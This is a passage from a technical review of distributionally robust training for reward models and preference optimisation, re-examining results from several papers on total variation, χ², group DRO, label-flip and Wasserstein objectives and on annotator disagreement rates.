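| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
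| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

In the single runs, ρ = 0.4 is the best setting, 2.9 points above average-loss training, but in the five-run means it is 11.3 points below. A standard error of 4.0 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 9 points between runs, so one run at 74.6 is not very surprising. But the single runs at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are also about 1.5 standard deviations above their means. Four runs this high are unlikely to occur by chance, so the single runs and the five-run experiments may have used different procedures, for example for choosing the best checkpoint.

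The paper's figures for individual reasoning tasks come from the single runs. Mandal and colleagues report gains of 23.4 points on mathematics, 3.1 on C++, 2.4 on JavaScript and 5.5 on Python. Each figure uses the radius that did best on that task, which was 0.4 for mathematics, 0.6 for Python and 0.8 for the other two. At all three radii, the five-run average is far below that of average-loss training. Each programming language has only 164 comparisons, so the gain on Python equals nine comparisons.

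### Where the reasoning gain comes from

RewardBench weights mathematics and code equally in its reasoning score, but the separate scores can change independently. The figures below come from single runs, and the code column averages six programming languages.

| Reward model | Objective | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all training data | Average loss | 47.7 | 82.8 |
| | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 61.7 | 83.9 |
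| | Total variation, ρ = 0.4 | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemma, one data source removed | Average loss | 57.0 | 84.8 |
| | χ², ρ = 0.4 | 64.7 | 21.8 |
| Mistral, all training data | Average loss | 51.0 | 92.0 |
| | Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 39.8 | 92.2 |
| | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 57.9 | 91.2 |
| | Total variation, ρ = 0.6 | 63.8 | 52.2 |

Code accuracy hardly changes at the radii where training works, although a model that had become better at judging reasoning would probably improve on code too. Mathematics scores can still rise when training fails. The χ² model prefers the faulty program in nearly four out of five code comparisons, yet it scores 7.7 points higher on mathematics than the average-loss model.

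Style could explain this, because people wrote the preferred solutions in the mathematics part and a language model wrote the rejected ones. A reward model that loses some of its preference for the language model's style will choose more of the human solutions, even if it can't check the mathematics. The largest gain was also measured against a low baseline, which scored 47.7 on mathematics. Three other average-loss runs of Gemma, on slightly reduced training data, scored between 55.0 and 57.0.

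The effect may be real, since the five-run means for reasoning rise at both ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. If mathematics is rare in the training data and the model has limited capacity, a robust loss could shift some of that capacity towards mathematics, as in the earlier example with length and correctness. Mandal and colleagues see no obvious reason why robust training should improve reasoning, and call for further study. Testing the same models on RM-Bench's style-matched comparisons would help to distinguish better reasoning from a change in stylistic preference.

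### Accuracy in and out of distribution

Held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback measure in-distribution accuracy, and HHH Alignment and MT Bench measure out-of-distribution accuracy. Unified-Feedback includes data from Anthropic, which also created HHH Alignment, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, whose developers also created MT Bench. Further runs leave out one of these sources, which makes the corresponding test set less similar to the training data.

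Each cell below gives the accuracy of a single Gemma run on Unified-Feedback, HHH Alignment and MT Bench, in that order. All runs use total variation.

| ρ | All training data | Without Anthropic's data | Without Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5 / 83.3 / 72.7 | 74.3 / 78.2 / 75.8 | 76.1 / 83.8 / 73.1 |
| 0.1 | 76.9 / 83.3 / 73.6 | 75.7 / 79.6 / 73.2 | 75.6 / 84.3 / 72.9 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 / 82.4 / 72.9 | 75.6 / 80.6 / 74.4 | 75.9 / 84.3 / 72.4 |
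| 0.4 | 76.2 / 81.0 / 72.9 | 75.8 / 76.9 / 74.1 | 74.0 / 80.6 / 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 76.0 / 83.8 / 73.5 | 75.3 / 78.2 / 72.7 | 71.0 / 76.4 / 69.4 |
| 0.8 | 75.6 / 82.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 80.6 / 74.9 | 72.0 / 75.9 / 69.8 |
| 1.0 | 75.4 / 83.3 / 71.9 | 72.5 / 74.1 / 69.0 | 71.4 / 75.9 / 69.8 |

Removing Anthropic's data from the training set lowers the average-loss model's accuracy on HHH Alignment by 5.1 points, so that test is only partly out of distribution for the models trained on all the data. Removing Chatbot Arena barely changes accuracy on MT Bench.

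At ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the six robust runs score on average 0.4 points higher than their baselines on Unified-Feedback, 0.6 higher on HHH Alignment and 0.6 lower on MT Bench. The HHH Alignment scores are all multiples of 1/216, which suggests that the test used 216 of the benchmark's 221 comparisons. The gain there amounts to eight more correct rankings out of 1,296 across the six runs. At these radii, OOD accuracy does not improve consistently, and there is no sign that ID accuracy falls.

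The gain in the middle column also depends on which baseline run it is measured against. For the χ² experiments, Mandal and colleagues report a second average-loss model, trained without Anthropic's data. It scored 75.5 on Unified-Feedback, 79.6 in the middle column and 73.6 on MT Bench, compared with 74.3, 78.2 and 75.8 for the first. The model trained with ρ = 0.2 scored 1.3 points higher than the first baseline on Unified-Feedback and 1.4 lower on MT Bench, but 0.1 and 0.8 points higher than the second.

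At larger radii, robust training lowers both ID and OOD accuracy. Without Chatbot Arena, accuracy at ρ = 0.6 is 5.1 points below the baseline on Unified-Feedback, 7.4 points below on HHH Alignment and 3.7 points below on MT Bench.

#### The χ² runs and why training fails

The χ² models, all trained without Anthropic's data, give a clearer view of the failure:

| ρ | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench | RewardBench average |
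|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| 0.05 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| 0.1 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| 0.2 | 75.8 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| 0.3 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| 0.4 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.5 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 59.3 |

In these runs, robust training hurt performance most on unfamiliar comparisons, where it was supposed to help, and the ID score was a poor guide to that loss. At ρ = 0.3, accuracy on Unified-Feedback is only 0.2 points below the baseline, but the RewardBench average is 5.5 points below it. At ρ = 0.4, the losses are 1.9 and 16.5 points.

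Noisy gradients are one possible cause, because large radii concentrate the weight on a few comparisons. But they can't be the whole explanation, because training worked with total variation at a radius of 0.2, where the effective number of comparisons in a batch of 16 is 8.7. A χ² radius of 0.4 leaves almost the same number, about 8.9.

The loss of preference calculated earlier for 80 per cent agreement fits better. The average-loss models misrank about 24 per cent of held-out comparisons. If the labels that the model can't learn to predict make up the same share of the data, the margins should reach zero at a radius of about 0.26 for total variation and 0.18 for χ². Accuracy drops between radii of 0.2 and 0.4 in the five-run means for total variation, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the χ² runs. Rankings based on very small margins may hold on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data. The single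 Gemma runs that kept their accuracy at ρ = 1.0 show that this failure is not inevitable.

### Robust DPO

The same reweighting brings larger gains in DPO. The Gemma figures are means of five runs, and the Mistral figures come from single runs on Unified-Feedback, HHH Alignment and MT Bench, in that order.

| ρ | Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Gemma, HHH Alignment | Gemma, MT Bench | Mistral, all three |
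|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 | 69.5 / 75.5 / 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 ± 0.02 | 68.9 ± 0.2 | 61.9 ± 0.07 | 69.7 / 77.3 / 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 62.5 ± 0.05 | 70.1 / 78.7 / 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 | 71.5 / 80.6 / 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 64.1 ± 0.8 | 72.2 / 80.1 / 71.9 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 | 72.1 / 79.6 / 73.1 |
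| 1.0 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 | 69.6 / 70.8 / 73.2 |

The improvement on Unified-Feedback is many times the run-to-run error, so variation between seeds does not explain it. For Gemma, though, the gain looks more like better training than added robustness, because at ρ = 0.8 accuracy rises by 3.5 points in distribution but only 1.4 on HHH Alignment and 2.4 on MT Bench. The best radius also differs between the tests, at 1.0 in distribution, 0.8 on HHH Alignment and 0.4 on MT Bench.

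Standard DPO may have learned too little. Its ID accuracy of 60.9 per cent is far below the 76.5 per cent of the reward model built on the same Gemma model. The policies trained for one epoch, at a learning rate that Mandal and colleagues had chosen for another algorithm. Putting more weight on badly ranked comparisons, where the loss is steeper, can speed up learning. Training the baseline for more epochs or at a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain remains.

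The Mistral results are the paper's best evidence that the robust loss helps. At radius ρ = 0.4, accuracy rises by 2.0 points in distribution, on Unified-Feedback, and by more out of distribution, with gains of 5.1 points on HHH Alignment and 4.4 on MT Bench. The gains grow fairly steadily with ρ before levelling off, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, there is only one run per radius, and the 5.1 points on HHH Alignment correspond to just 11 comparisons.

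For policies trained on a smaller set of 20,000 comparisons, the average RewardBench score rises from 50.3 with standard DPO to 57.0 at ρ = 1.0. Most of the gain again comes from mathematics, where a rise from 13.2 to 52.1 per cent accounts for 4.9 of the 6.7 points.

### Robust PPO

Mandal and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained each policy on 5,000 items, using a reward model with the same ρ as the policy, and PPO itself gave more weight to prompts where the policy did worst. They tried applying these weights to the rewards and to the policy's loss, and chose the rewards after comparing single runs on the test sets.

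A policy ranks a comparison correctly if it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. These scores are weak evidence of how good the policy's own answers are. The table has the same layout as the one for DPO.

| ρ | Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Gemma, HHH Alignment | Gemma, MT Bench | Mistral, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 36.8 / 42.1 / 31.3 |
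| 0.1 | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 48.4 / 57.4 / 57.8 |
| 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 49.6 / 52.3 / 57.0 |
| 0.4 | 59.9 ± 0.2 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 | 42.8 / 37.0 / 44.3 |
| 0.6 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.2 | 37.3 / 34.3 / 28.1 |
| 0.8 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 59.6 ± 0.4 | 47.8 / 51.9 / 54.0 |
| 1.0 | 59.8 ± 0.1 | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 37.5 / 44.0 / 32.9 |

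For Gemma, most differences are within the run-to-run error. The largest gain is 1.7 points on MT Bench at ρ = 0.1, with a standard error of about 1.0. An earlier single run showed a gain of 4.9 points at the same setting. The policies score about the same at every radius, although many reward models at ρ = 0.4 and above failed on RewardBench. Ten minutes of training on 5,000 items may have changed the policy too little for the reward model to matter.

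Mistral gained up to 26.5 points on MT Bench, but over a PPO baseline that was probably faulty. Ordinary PPO left the model well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, while standard DPO brought the same model to between 67 and 76 per cent. The better robust runs only brought it back to around chance.

The Gemma policy's reasoning score on RewardBench rises by 10.0 points at ρ = 0.1, based on a single run. Its mathematics score rises from 14.1 to 38.3 per cent, and its code score falls from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent.

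The convergence theorem for robust policy training covers natural policy gradient, a different algorithm from PPO, and requires every item in a batch to keep some minimum weight, so it doesn't establish whether the method works in practice. The worst-case weights under total variation usually violate this condition once ρ reaches 1/n, where n is the batch size, because at least one item then loses all its weight. With the batch size of 8 per GPU used here, that threshold is ρ = 0.125.

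### Reward models trained with CVaR

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model explicitly with CVaR and reported its accuracy both in and out of distribution. Related work applies robustness to other steps. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses CVaR to plan actions, after a separate estimator has learned the rewards from comparisons that may have flipped labels. Sahu and Wells make the policy update robust and take the reward model as given.

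*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends robust preference training from pairs to ranked lists of answers. With clean labels and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ordinary listwise method reaches a Kendall's τ of 0.390, while the robust version reaches 0.380 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.376 at ρ = 0.1. Converted to pairwise accuracy, these drops are 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points.

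The closest evidence on CVaR comes from Mandal and colleagues' runs at ρ = 1.0. At this radius, total variation puts all the weight on the hardest comparison in the batch, as CVaR does when α is at most 1/n for a batch of n comparisons. With 16 comparisons per batch, these runs amount to minibatch CVaR training at α = 0.06. The five-run average on RewardBench is 46.4, compared with 72.3 for average-loss training. The three single runs lost between 1.1 and 4.7 points on Unified-Feedback, up to 7.9 on HHH Alignment and between 0.8 and 6.8 on MT Bench. Because α is so small in these runs, they are little guide to moderate settings such as α = 0.5, where half of each batch would still contribute to the gradient.

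## Is it better to be robust over groups or preferences than over single comparisons?

An objective that reweights single comparisons can give more weight to any badly ranked comparison, even one labeled wrongly by accident. Two narrower kinds of robustness restrict how the data may change. One moves weight only between named groups, such as countries or topics, and the other lets each label flip with a limited probability. In theory, both can preserve rankings that reweighting single comparisons erases. In experiments with constructed distribution shifts, robust versions of DPO have mostly beaten the ordinary version, often without doing worse on the training mix. But where researchers tested the parts of a robust objective separately, reweighting groups contributed little. None of these experiments used a robust loss to train a separate reward model.

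### How group DRO works

Group DRO minimises the mean loss of the group where that loss is highest:

minimise over the model's parameters: max over weights w of Σ w_g · (mean loss on group g)

The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. Training that did this at every step would jump from one group to another, so the usual algorithm changes the weights gradually. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply it to DPO by alternating between the weights and the policy:

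1. Draw a comparison from one of the groups and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the comparison's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Large groups come up more often, so the second and third steps also divide by the group's share of the data to keep a group from gaining weight just by being large. The weights reflect each group's accumulated losses. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.51 and 1.06, then with η = 0.1 the second group's weight rises to 0.63 after ten updates of both weights. If only the final layer is trained, which makes the loss convex, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps.

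Sagawa and Hashimoto found that group DRO improved neural networks' worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the network does worst) only when strong regularisation or early stopping kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

### Two groups that disagree

Suppose 90 per cent of annotators belong to group A, which prefers the longer of two answers 80 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent belong to group B, which prefers it 30 per cent of the time.

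| Training | Probability for the longer answer, A / B | Loss, A / B | Mean loss | Accuracy, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, group hidden | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 1.06 | 0.56 | 80% / 30% |
| Worst-group loss, group hidden | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.69 | no ranking |
| Average loss, group named in the prompt | 0.80 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.51 | 80% / 70% |

If the model can't see the group, average-loss training leads it to predict a 0.75 probability that the longer answer is preferred. The worst-group objective raises group B's weight from 0.1 to 0.6, so half of the weighted labels favour the longer answer and the predicted probability falls to 0.5. This reduces the worst-group loss by a third, but neither way of ranking the answers is accurate for both groups. Always ranking the longer answer first is right on only 30 per cent of group B's comparisons, and always ranking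 the shorter first is right on only 20 per cent of group A's.

A milder version limits how far the group proportions may move. With a total variation radius ρ on the proportions, the implied probability is 0.75 − ρ/2, compared with 0.75 − ρ for the same radius on single comparisons. The ranking therefore stays the same up to ρ = 0.5 instead of 0.25. Moving weight between groups has a smaller effect because each group contains people of both opinions.

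Robustness over groups has a larger advantage when the groups agree on the ranking. If group B preferred the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, even the full worst-group objective would give a probability of 0.6 and keep the ranking, because the longer answer has a majority in every mixture of the two groups. Reweighting single comparisons would still erase the preference at ρ = 0.28.

Naming the group in the prompt solves the problem without a robust objective. With enough capacity, a model trained on average loss finds the best probability for each group. The worst-group objective is less precise here, since any probability between 0.58 and 0.94 for group A keeps that group's loss below group B's. Ramesh and colleagues derive a similar result for policies, showing that when the prompt names the group and the policy is unrestricted, the best policy for the worst group is the same as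 the ordinary one. Group DRO can then help only if capacity or data are limited, or if training is imperfect. Naming the group also requires the system to know which group a user belongs to.

### Flipping labels instead of moving weight

Jian and Yang's preference-level set, in which each label may flip with probability up to ρ, leads to a simple training loss. Flipping the label of a comparison with margin m changes its loss by exactly m, because log(1 + exp(m)) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + m. A flip therefore raises the loss only if the margin is positive, and the worst case is

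loss(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

For positive margins, this is the same as label smoothing, an older technique that trains as if a fixed share of labels were wrong. The best margin for a comparison is therefore the bounded value log((1 − ρ)/ρ) given earlier, which is 1.39 at ρ = 0.2, however often training repeats the comparison. Unlike reweighting, the penalty still has an effect when the model can fit every training label.

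In the earlier example, 95 per cent of people agree on clear comparisons and 60 per cent agree on contested ones. If a share s of people prefer an answer, the best probability to assign to that preference under label flips is s(1 − ρ), or one half if s(1 − ρ) is below one half.

| ρ | Clear, total variation over single comparisons | Contested, total variation over single comparisons | Clear, label flips | Contested, label flips |
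|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Total variation has one budget for the whole dataset, while label flips have a separate budget for each comparison. With label flips, contested comparisons therefore lose their ranking first and clear ones keep theirs. That seems the better way to fail, since a wrong choice matters less when people are almost evenly split.

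### Survey answers from five countries

Ramesh and colleagues call their method group robust preference optimisation, or GRPO, an abbreviation it shares with an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. They first tested it on an artificial task with two groups, eight actions and 300 comparisons. Over 20 random seeds, it had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training, and the actions it chose lost less reward in the worst group. It also beat a simpler method that weights each group by the inverse of its size, though by less when the groups differed only in size.

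As the formulas are printed, both groups in this task assign the same reward to every action, so they don't disagree. Fitting one group conflicts with fitting the other only because the model's features come in a different order for each group, while the model has to use the same four weights for both. The result is therefore evidence that group DRO helps when the model's capacity is limited.

The second test used real opinions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that records how people in each country answered. Ramesh and colleagues took questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan and trained Gemma 2B on them, naming the country in the prompt. The preferred answer was the most popular option in that country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They replaced DPO with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared distance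 from a fixed target margin instead of the logistic loss.

Averaged over five seeds, the worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO in the worst country, and its losses were more even across countries. Training gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups, where the model was least accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which aren't the smallest groups, so balancing the countries by size would not have been enough.

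These results measure accuracy when the proportions of countries change, with every country represented in training. The main measures describe only the worst country, so they don't show any loss of average accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They also report no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and propose a compromise between the average and worst-group objectives. The labels hide disagreement within countries, since an option chosen by 51 per cent counts the same as one chosen by everyone.

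### Changing the mix of two rewards

Robustness over preferences doesn't require named groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts KL and Wasserstein sets around the distribution of whole comparisons. Both versions work like the KL and Wasserstein methods for single comparisons described earlier, but the experiments test them on a controlled change in preferences.

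In the first experiment, a classifier scores how strongly a text expresses anger and fear. Two completions of each prompt form a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model draws the label from a mixed reward:

reward = α · anger + (1 − α) · fear

Training uses α = 0.1, so fear dominates the reward mix. The test varies α from 0 to 1 and measures reward, not accuracy. The reward of the GPT-2 policy trained with DPO falls sharply as α rises, while both robust policies stay stable and beat DPO under shift. The same happens with a geometric mix of the two rewards. It is less clear whether the robust policies do worse than DPO at the training mix. Xu and colleagues write that DPO does best when the test mix is close to the training mix, which could mean that it beats the robust policies there or only that its own reward is highest there.

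The test is narrower than the range of α values suggests. For the additive mix, the policy's average reward is a straight line between its average fear score at α = 0 and its average anger score at α = 1, so those two scores determine the whole curve. With invented scores, a policy with 0.8 for fear and 0.2 for anger would have an average reward of 0.74 at α = 0.1 and 0.26 at α = 0.9. A policy with 0.6 for both would have an average reward of 0.6 everywhere, which is lower than the first policy's at the training mix but higher once α exceeds one third. A flat curve shows only that the policy expresses the two emotions about equally, which could also happen if training had barely changed it. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model would help to tell whether that is the cause.

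The labels are also very noisy. Each emotion score lies between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two completions differ by at most 1. Unless the rewards are rescaled first, the better completion is labelled as preferred with a probability of at most 0.73. The robust methods could be doing better partly because they overfit less to random labels.

#### Unseen objectives

A second experiment used ArmoRM, the reward model from Hong and colleagues' test, which also gives separate scores for qualities such as honesty and coherence. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on an equal mix of two of these scores and evaluated it on five of them. They repeated this for three pairs of training scores, and both robust versions beat DPO on all five scores every time.

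When the training pair was correctness and helpfulness, the five test scores included both qualities, and the robust policies did better on those too. The gain therefore looks more like better training than added robustness. The unseen scores included coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score, which probably overlap with correctness and helpfulness.

#### General benchmarks

Xu and colleagues also trained models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on a public leaderboard of general tasks. Jian and Yang later ran ordinary DPO on the same Llama models with different training data and tested it on the same leaderboard, which gives a reference point. The table shows accuracy in per cent on tests of instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MuSR).

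| Model | Training | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | DPO, Xu and colleagues | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| | KL-robust DPO, Xu and colleagues | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| | DPO, Jian and Yang | 62 | 21 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | DPO, Xu and colleagues | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| | KL-robust DPO, Xu and colleagues | 75 | 22 | 36 |
| | DPO, Jian and Yang | 75 | 20 | 38 |

The robust version's gains in mathematics are large, but the first DPO baseline was weak. After ordinary DPO, its 8-billion-parameter model solved 3 per cent of the problems, while a 1-billion-parameter model in the same study solved 7 or 8 per cent. With robust training, the larger model only matched the level of ordinary DPO in the other study. Robust training may have protected the model from a damaging training run, which is useful but different from handling a shift in preferences.

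### Robust regression on reward differences

Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM tasks with REBEL, an online method that fits the policy to differences in reward. At each round, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training minimises

( (1/η) · [change in log-probability of answer 1 − change for answer 2] − [reward 1 − reward 2] )²

where η is a step size and the changes are relative to the policy at the start of the round. DRO-REBEL replaces the average of these squared errors with their worst case over a Wasserstein, KL or χ² set.

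On the emotion task, training again used α = 0.1, and the metric was the average mixed reward on 64 held-out prompts. DPO and ordinary REBEL had high rewards at the training mix, but their rewards fell linearly as α moved away from it. The robust versions of DPO improved on this modestly, and the robust versions of REBEL improved on it more. The χ² version was the most stable. But with 64 prompts, small differences could be noise. If rewards for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each average would be about 0.04.

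On the ArmoRM task, the robust versions of REBEL earned higher reward than the robust versions of DPO on the three unseen objectives, measured on 128 prompts. But REBEL's update uses the size of the reward difference between two answers, while DPO's uses only which answer was preferred, so REBEL's advantage partly reflects this extra information. A fair test of robustness therefore compares robust REBEL with ordinary REBEL.

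The third test used a less artificial shift. Sahu and Wells trained Llama models on prompts from HelpSteer2, with ArmoRM choosing the best and worst of ten answers, and tested them on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the prompts, answers and judges all changed at once. They report that DRO-REBEL outperformed the other methods. Their "win" rate is the share of test pairs for which training raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This is the pairwise accuracy of the implicit reward, so it measures how well the policy ranks existing answers. No people or judge model compared the answers the policies wrote.

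#### How much data the robust versions need

Both papers also study how much data robust training needs when the policy depends linearly on fixed features. Xu and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, the parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound would take 16 times as much data, instead of 4 times as much. Sahu and Wells argue that the proof is missing a step, because it applies a bound for fixed parameters to parameters chosen using the data. They prove the faster n^(−1/2) rate for REBEL with Wasserstein and KL sets. Both results concern how quickly training approaches the robust optimum, and neither shows whether that optimum does better under a real shift.

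### Three kinds of shift in one benchmark

TPO, Jian and Yang's method, combines group weights, the label-flip penalty and small changes to the prompt's numerical representation, each with its own radius. Each training step first shifts the representation in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights, and then updates the policy.

The benchmark again mixes anger and fear, this time with α = 0.2 in training. For each prompt, the starting model writes eight completions, and those with the highest and lowest mixed reward form a comparison. A clustering algorithm sorts the comparisons into six groups. The tests then change one thing at a time:

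- the group proportions, from a range of 3 to 40 per cent to equal shares
- at most one word per prompt, replaced by a synonym
- the value of α, from 0.2 to 0.8.

A fourth test combines all three changes. The metric is pairwise accuracy. Jian and Yang chose the settings by average accuracy on in-distribution validation data only. The table compares DPO with the full method, and the shifted columns show averages over the four tests.

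| Underlying language model | ID, DPO | ID, TPO | Shifted, DPO | Shifted, TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 86.9 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 78.6 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 88.8 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 85.2 | 90.6 | 84.0 | 89.2 |

TPO does not reduce accuracy on the training mix for any of the four models. For the two Qwen models, accuracy rises by 2.5 to 3 points more under shift than in distribution, a sign of added robustness. For the smaller Qwen model, the gains on the four shifts are between 3.5 and 5 times their standard error over three runs. The Llama models gain at least as much in distribution as under shift, so for them TPO looks like a better way to train in general. In both families, the DPO baseline is less accurate for the larger model, which suggests that DPO may have been undertrained.

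The gains in worst-group accuracy were measured on small groups. For the smaller Qwen model, worst-group accuracy in distribution rises from 77.8 to 85.1 per cent. Several of the scores without the full method are multiples of 1/198, which suggests a group of 66 comparisons tested in three runs. If so, the gain is about five comparisons per run, and the choice of test data alone would give the 77.8 per cent a standard error of about 5 points.

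#### Which part does the work?

Jian and Yang also trained the smaller Qwen model with one part of the method at a time:

| Objective | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy, mean of four tests | Worst-group accuracy after the group shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| Group weights only | 84.9 | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| Label-flip penalty only | 85.6 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| Prompt changes only | 85.9 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
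| All three (TPO) | 87.0 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 78.9 |

Group weights lower in-distribution accuracy by 2 points and barely improve it under shift, even when the shift is a change in group proportions. Prompt changes help more there, although that test doesn't change the prompts' wording. They also beat the label-flip penalty when the preferences change, with an average accuracy of 85.0 per cent compared with 83.3. So on this benchmark, the best single part isn't the one designed for the shift being tested. Wasserstein DPO, which also makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input, performs almost as well as the version with prompt changes only. A general smoothing effect would explain these results better than protection against a particular shift.

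The search also limited how far the group weights could move from the training proportions. The largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, but the total variation distance between the training proportions and the equal shares of the test mix is 0.32. The test mix therefore lay outside every ambiguity set they tried, and the group objective's guarantee didn't cover it.

### Constructed and real shifts

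Moving most of the weight from fear to anger reverses few rankings. The smaller Qwen model trained with DPO is 86.9 per cent accurate when fear has most of the weight and 82.9 per cent accurate when anger does. If the two mixes had disagreed about most test pairs, its accuracy would have fallen below one half. The example with groups A and B, where the majority preference reverses, is a much harder case.

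In all of the emotion tests, the same classifier scores the training and test data, and both emotions already have some weight in training, so the shift only changes the mix of two known rewards. A harder test would move the weight to joy, which has none in training, or replace the classifier with human judges. The survey data contain real disagreement between countries, but every test country also appears in training. Holding out one country would test the model on a new population. Of these tests, the move from HelpSteer2 to HH-RLHF is closest to what happens when a developer's data don't match its users.

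The ambiguity set determines how much a developer needs to know about the direction of a shift. Group DRO covers only mixtures of its groups. In the two-group example, these are populations in which between 30 and 80 per cent prefer the longer answer, so it does not cover a new population in which only 10 per cent do. The groups also have to separate the people who disagree. If a developer grouped the same comparisons by topic, and each topic had the same mix of annotators, every group would prefer the longer answer 75 per cent of the time. Minimising the worst-group loss would then give 0.75, the same as average-loss training, and group B would gain nothing.

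The KL, Wasserstein and label-flip methods don't require anyone to specify the direction of the shift, and they did well on shifts that weren't used to tune TPO. Their gains may come from smoothing or from weak baselines, so a stronger test would compare them with DPO with its own tuned learning rate, early stopping and label smoothing.

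## What does label noise do to training on the hardest comparisons?

Once a reward model has learned most of its task, many of its highest losses come from comparisons with wrong or disputed labels. An objective that concentrates on the hardest comparisons gives these labels extra weight. The harm depends on how common such labels are.

### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 12,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five people. Annotators preferred different answers in 24 per cent of them, leaving out cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The dataset's weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.389. Less than 24 per cent of all labels go against the majority, because only some of the labels on each disputed comparison do.

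Agreement also depends on the task. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared replies to people with dementia and reached a kappa of 0.52. Judgements of which argument is more persuasive are much less consistent. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed 56 per cent of the time and that about 35 per cent of votes went against the majority.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of them. If each person picks their usual favourite with a fixed probability every time, that probability is 80 per cent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so about one label in five goes against the annotator's usual preference. The true rate of reversals is probably a little lower, because participants could also switch to "about the same".

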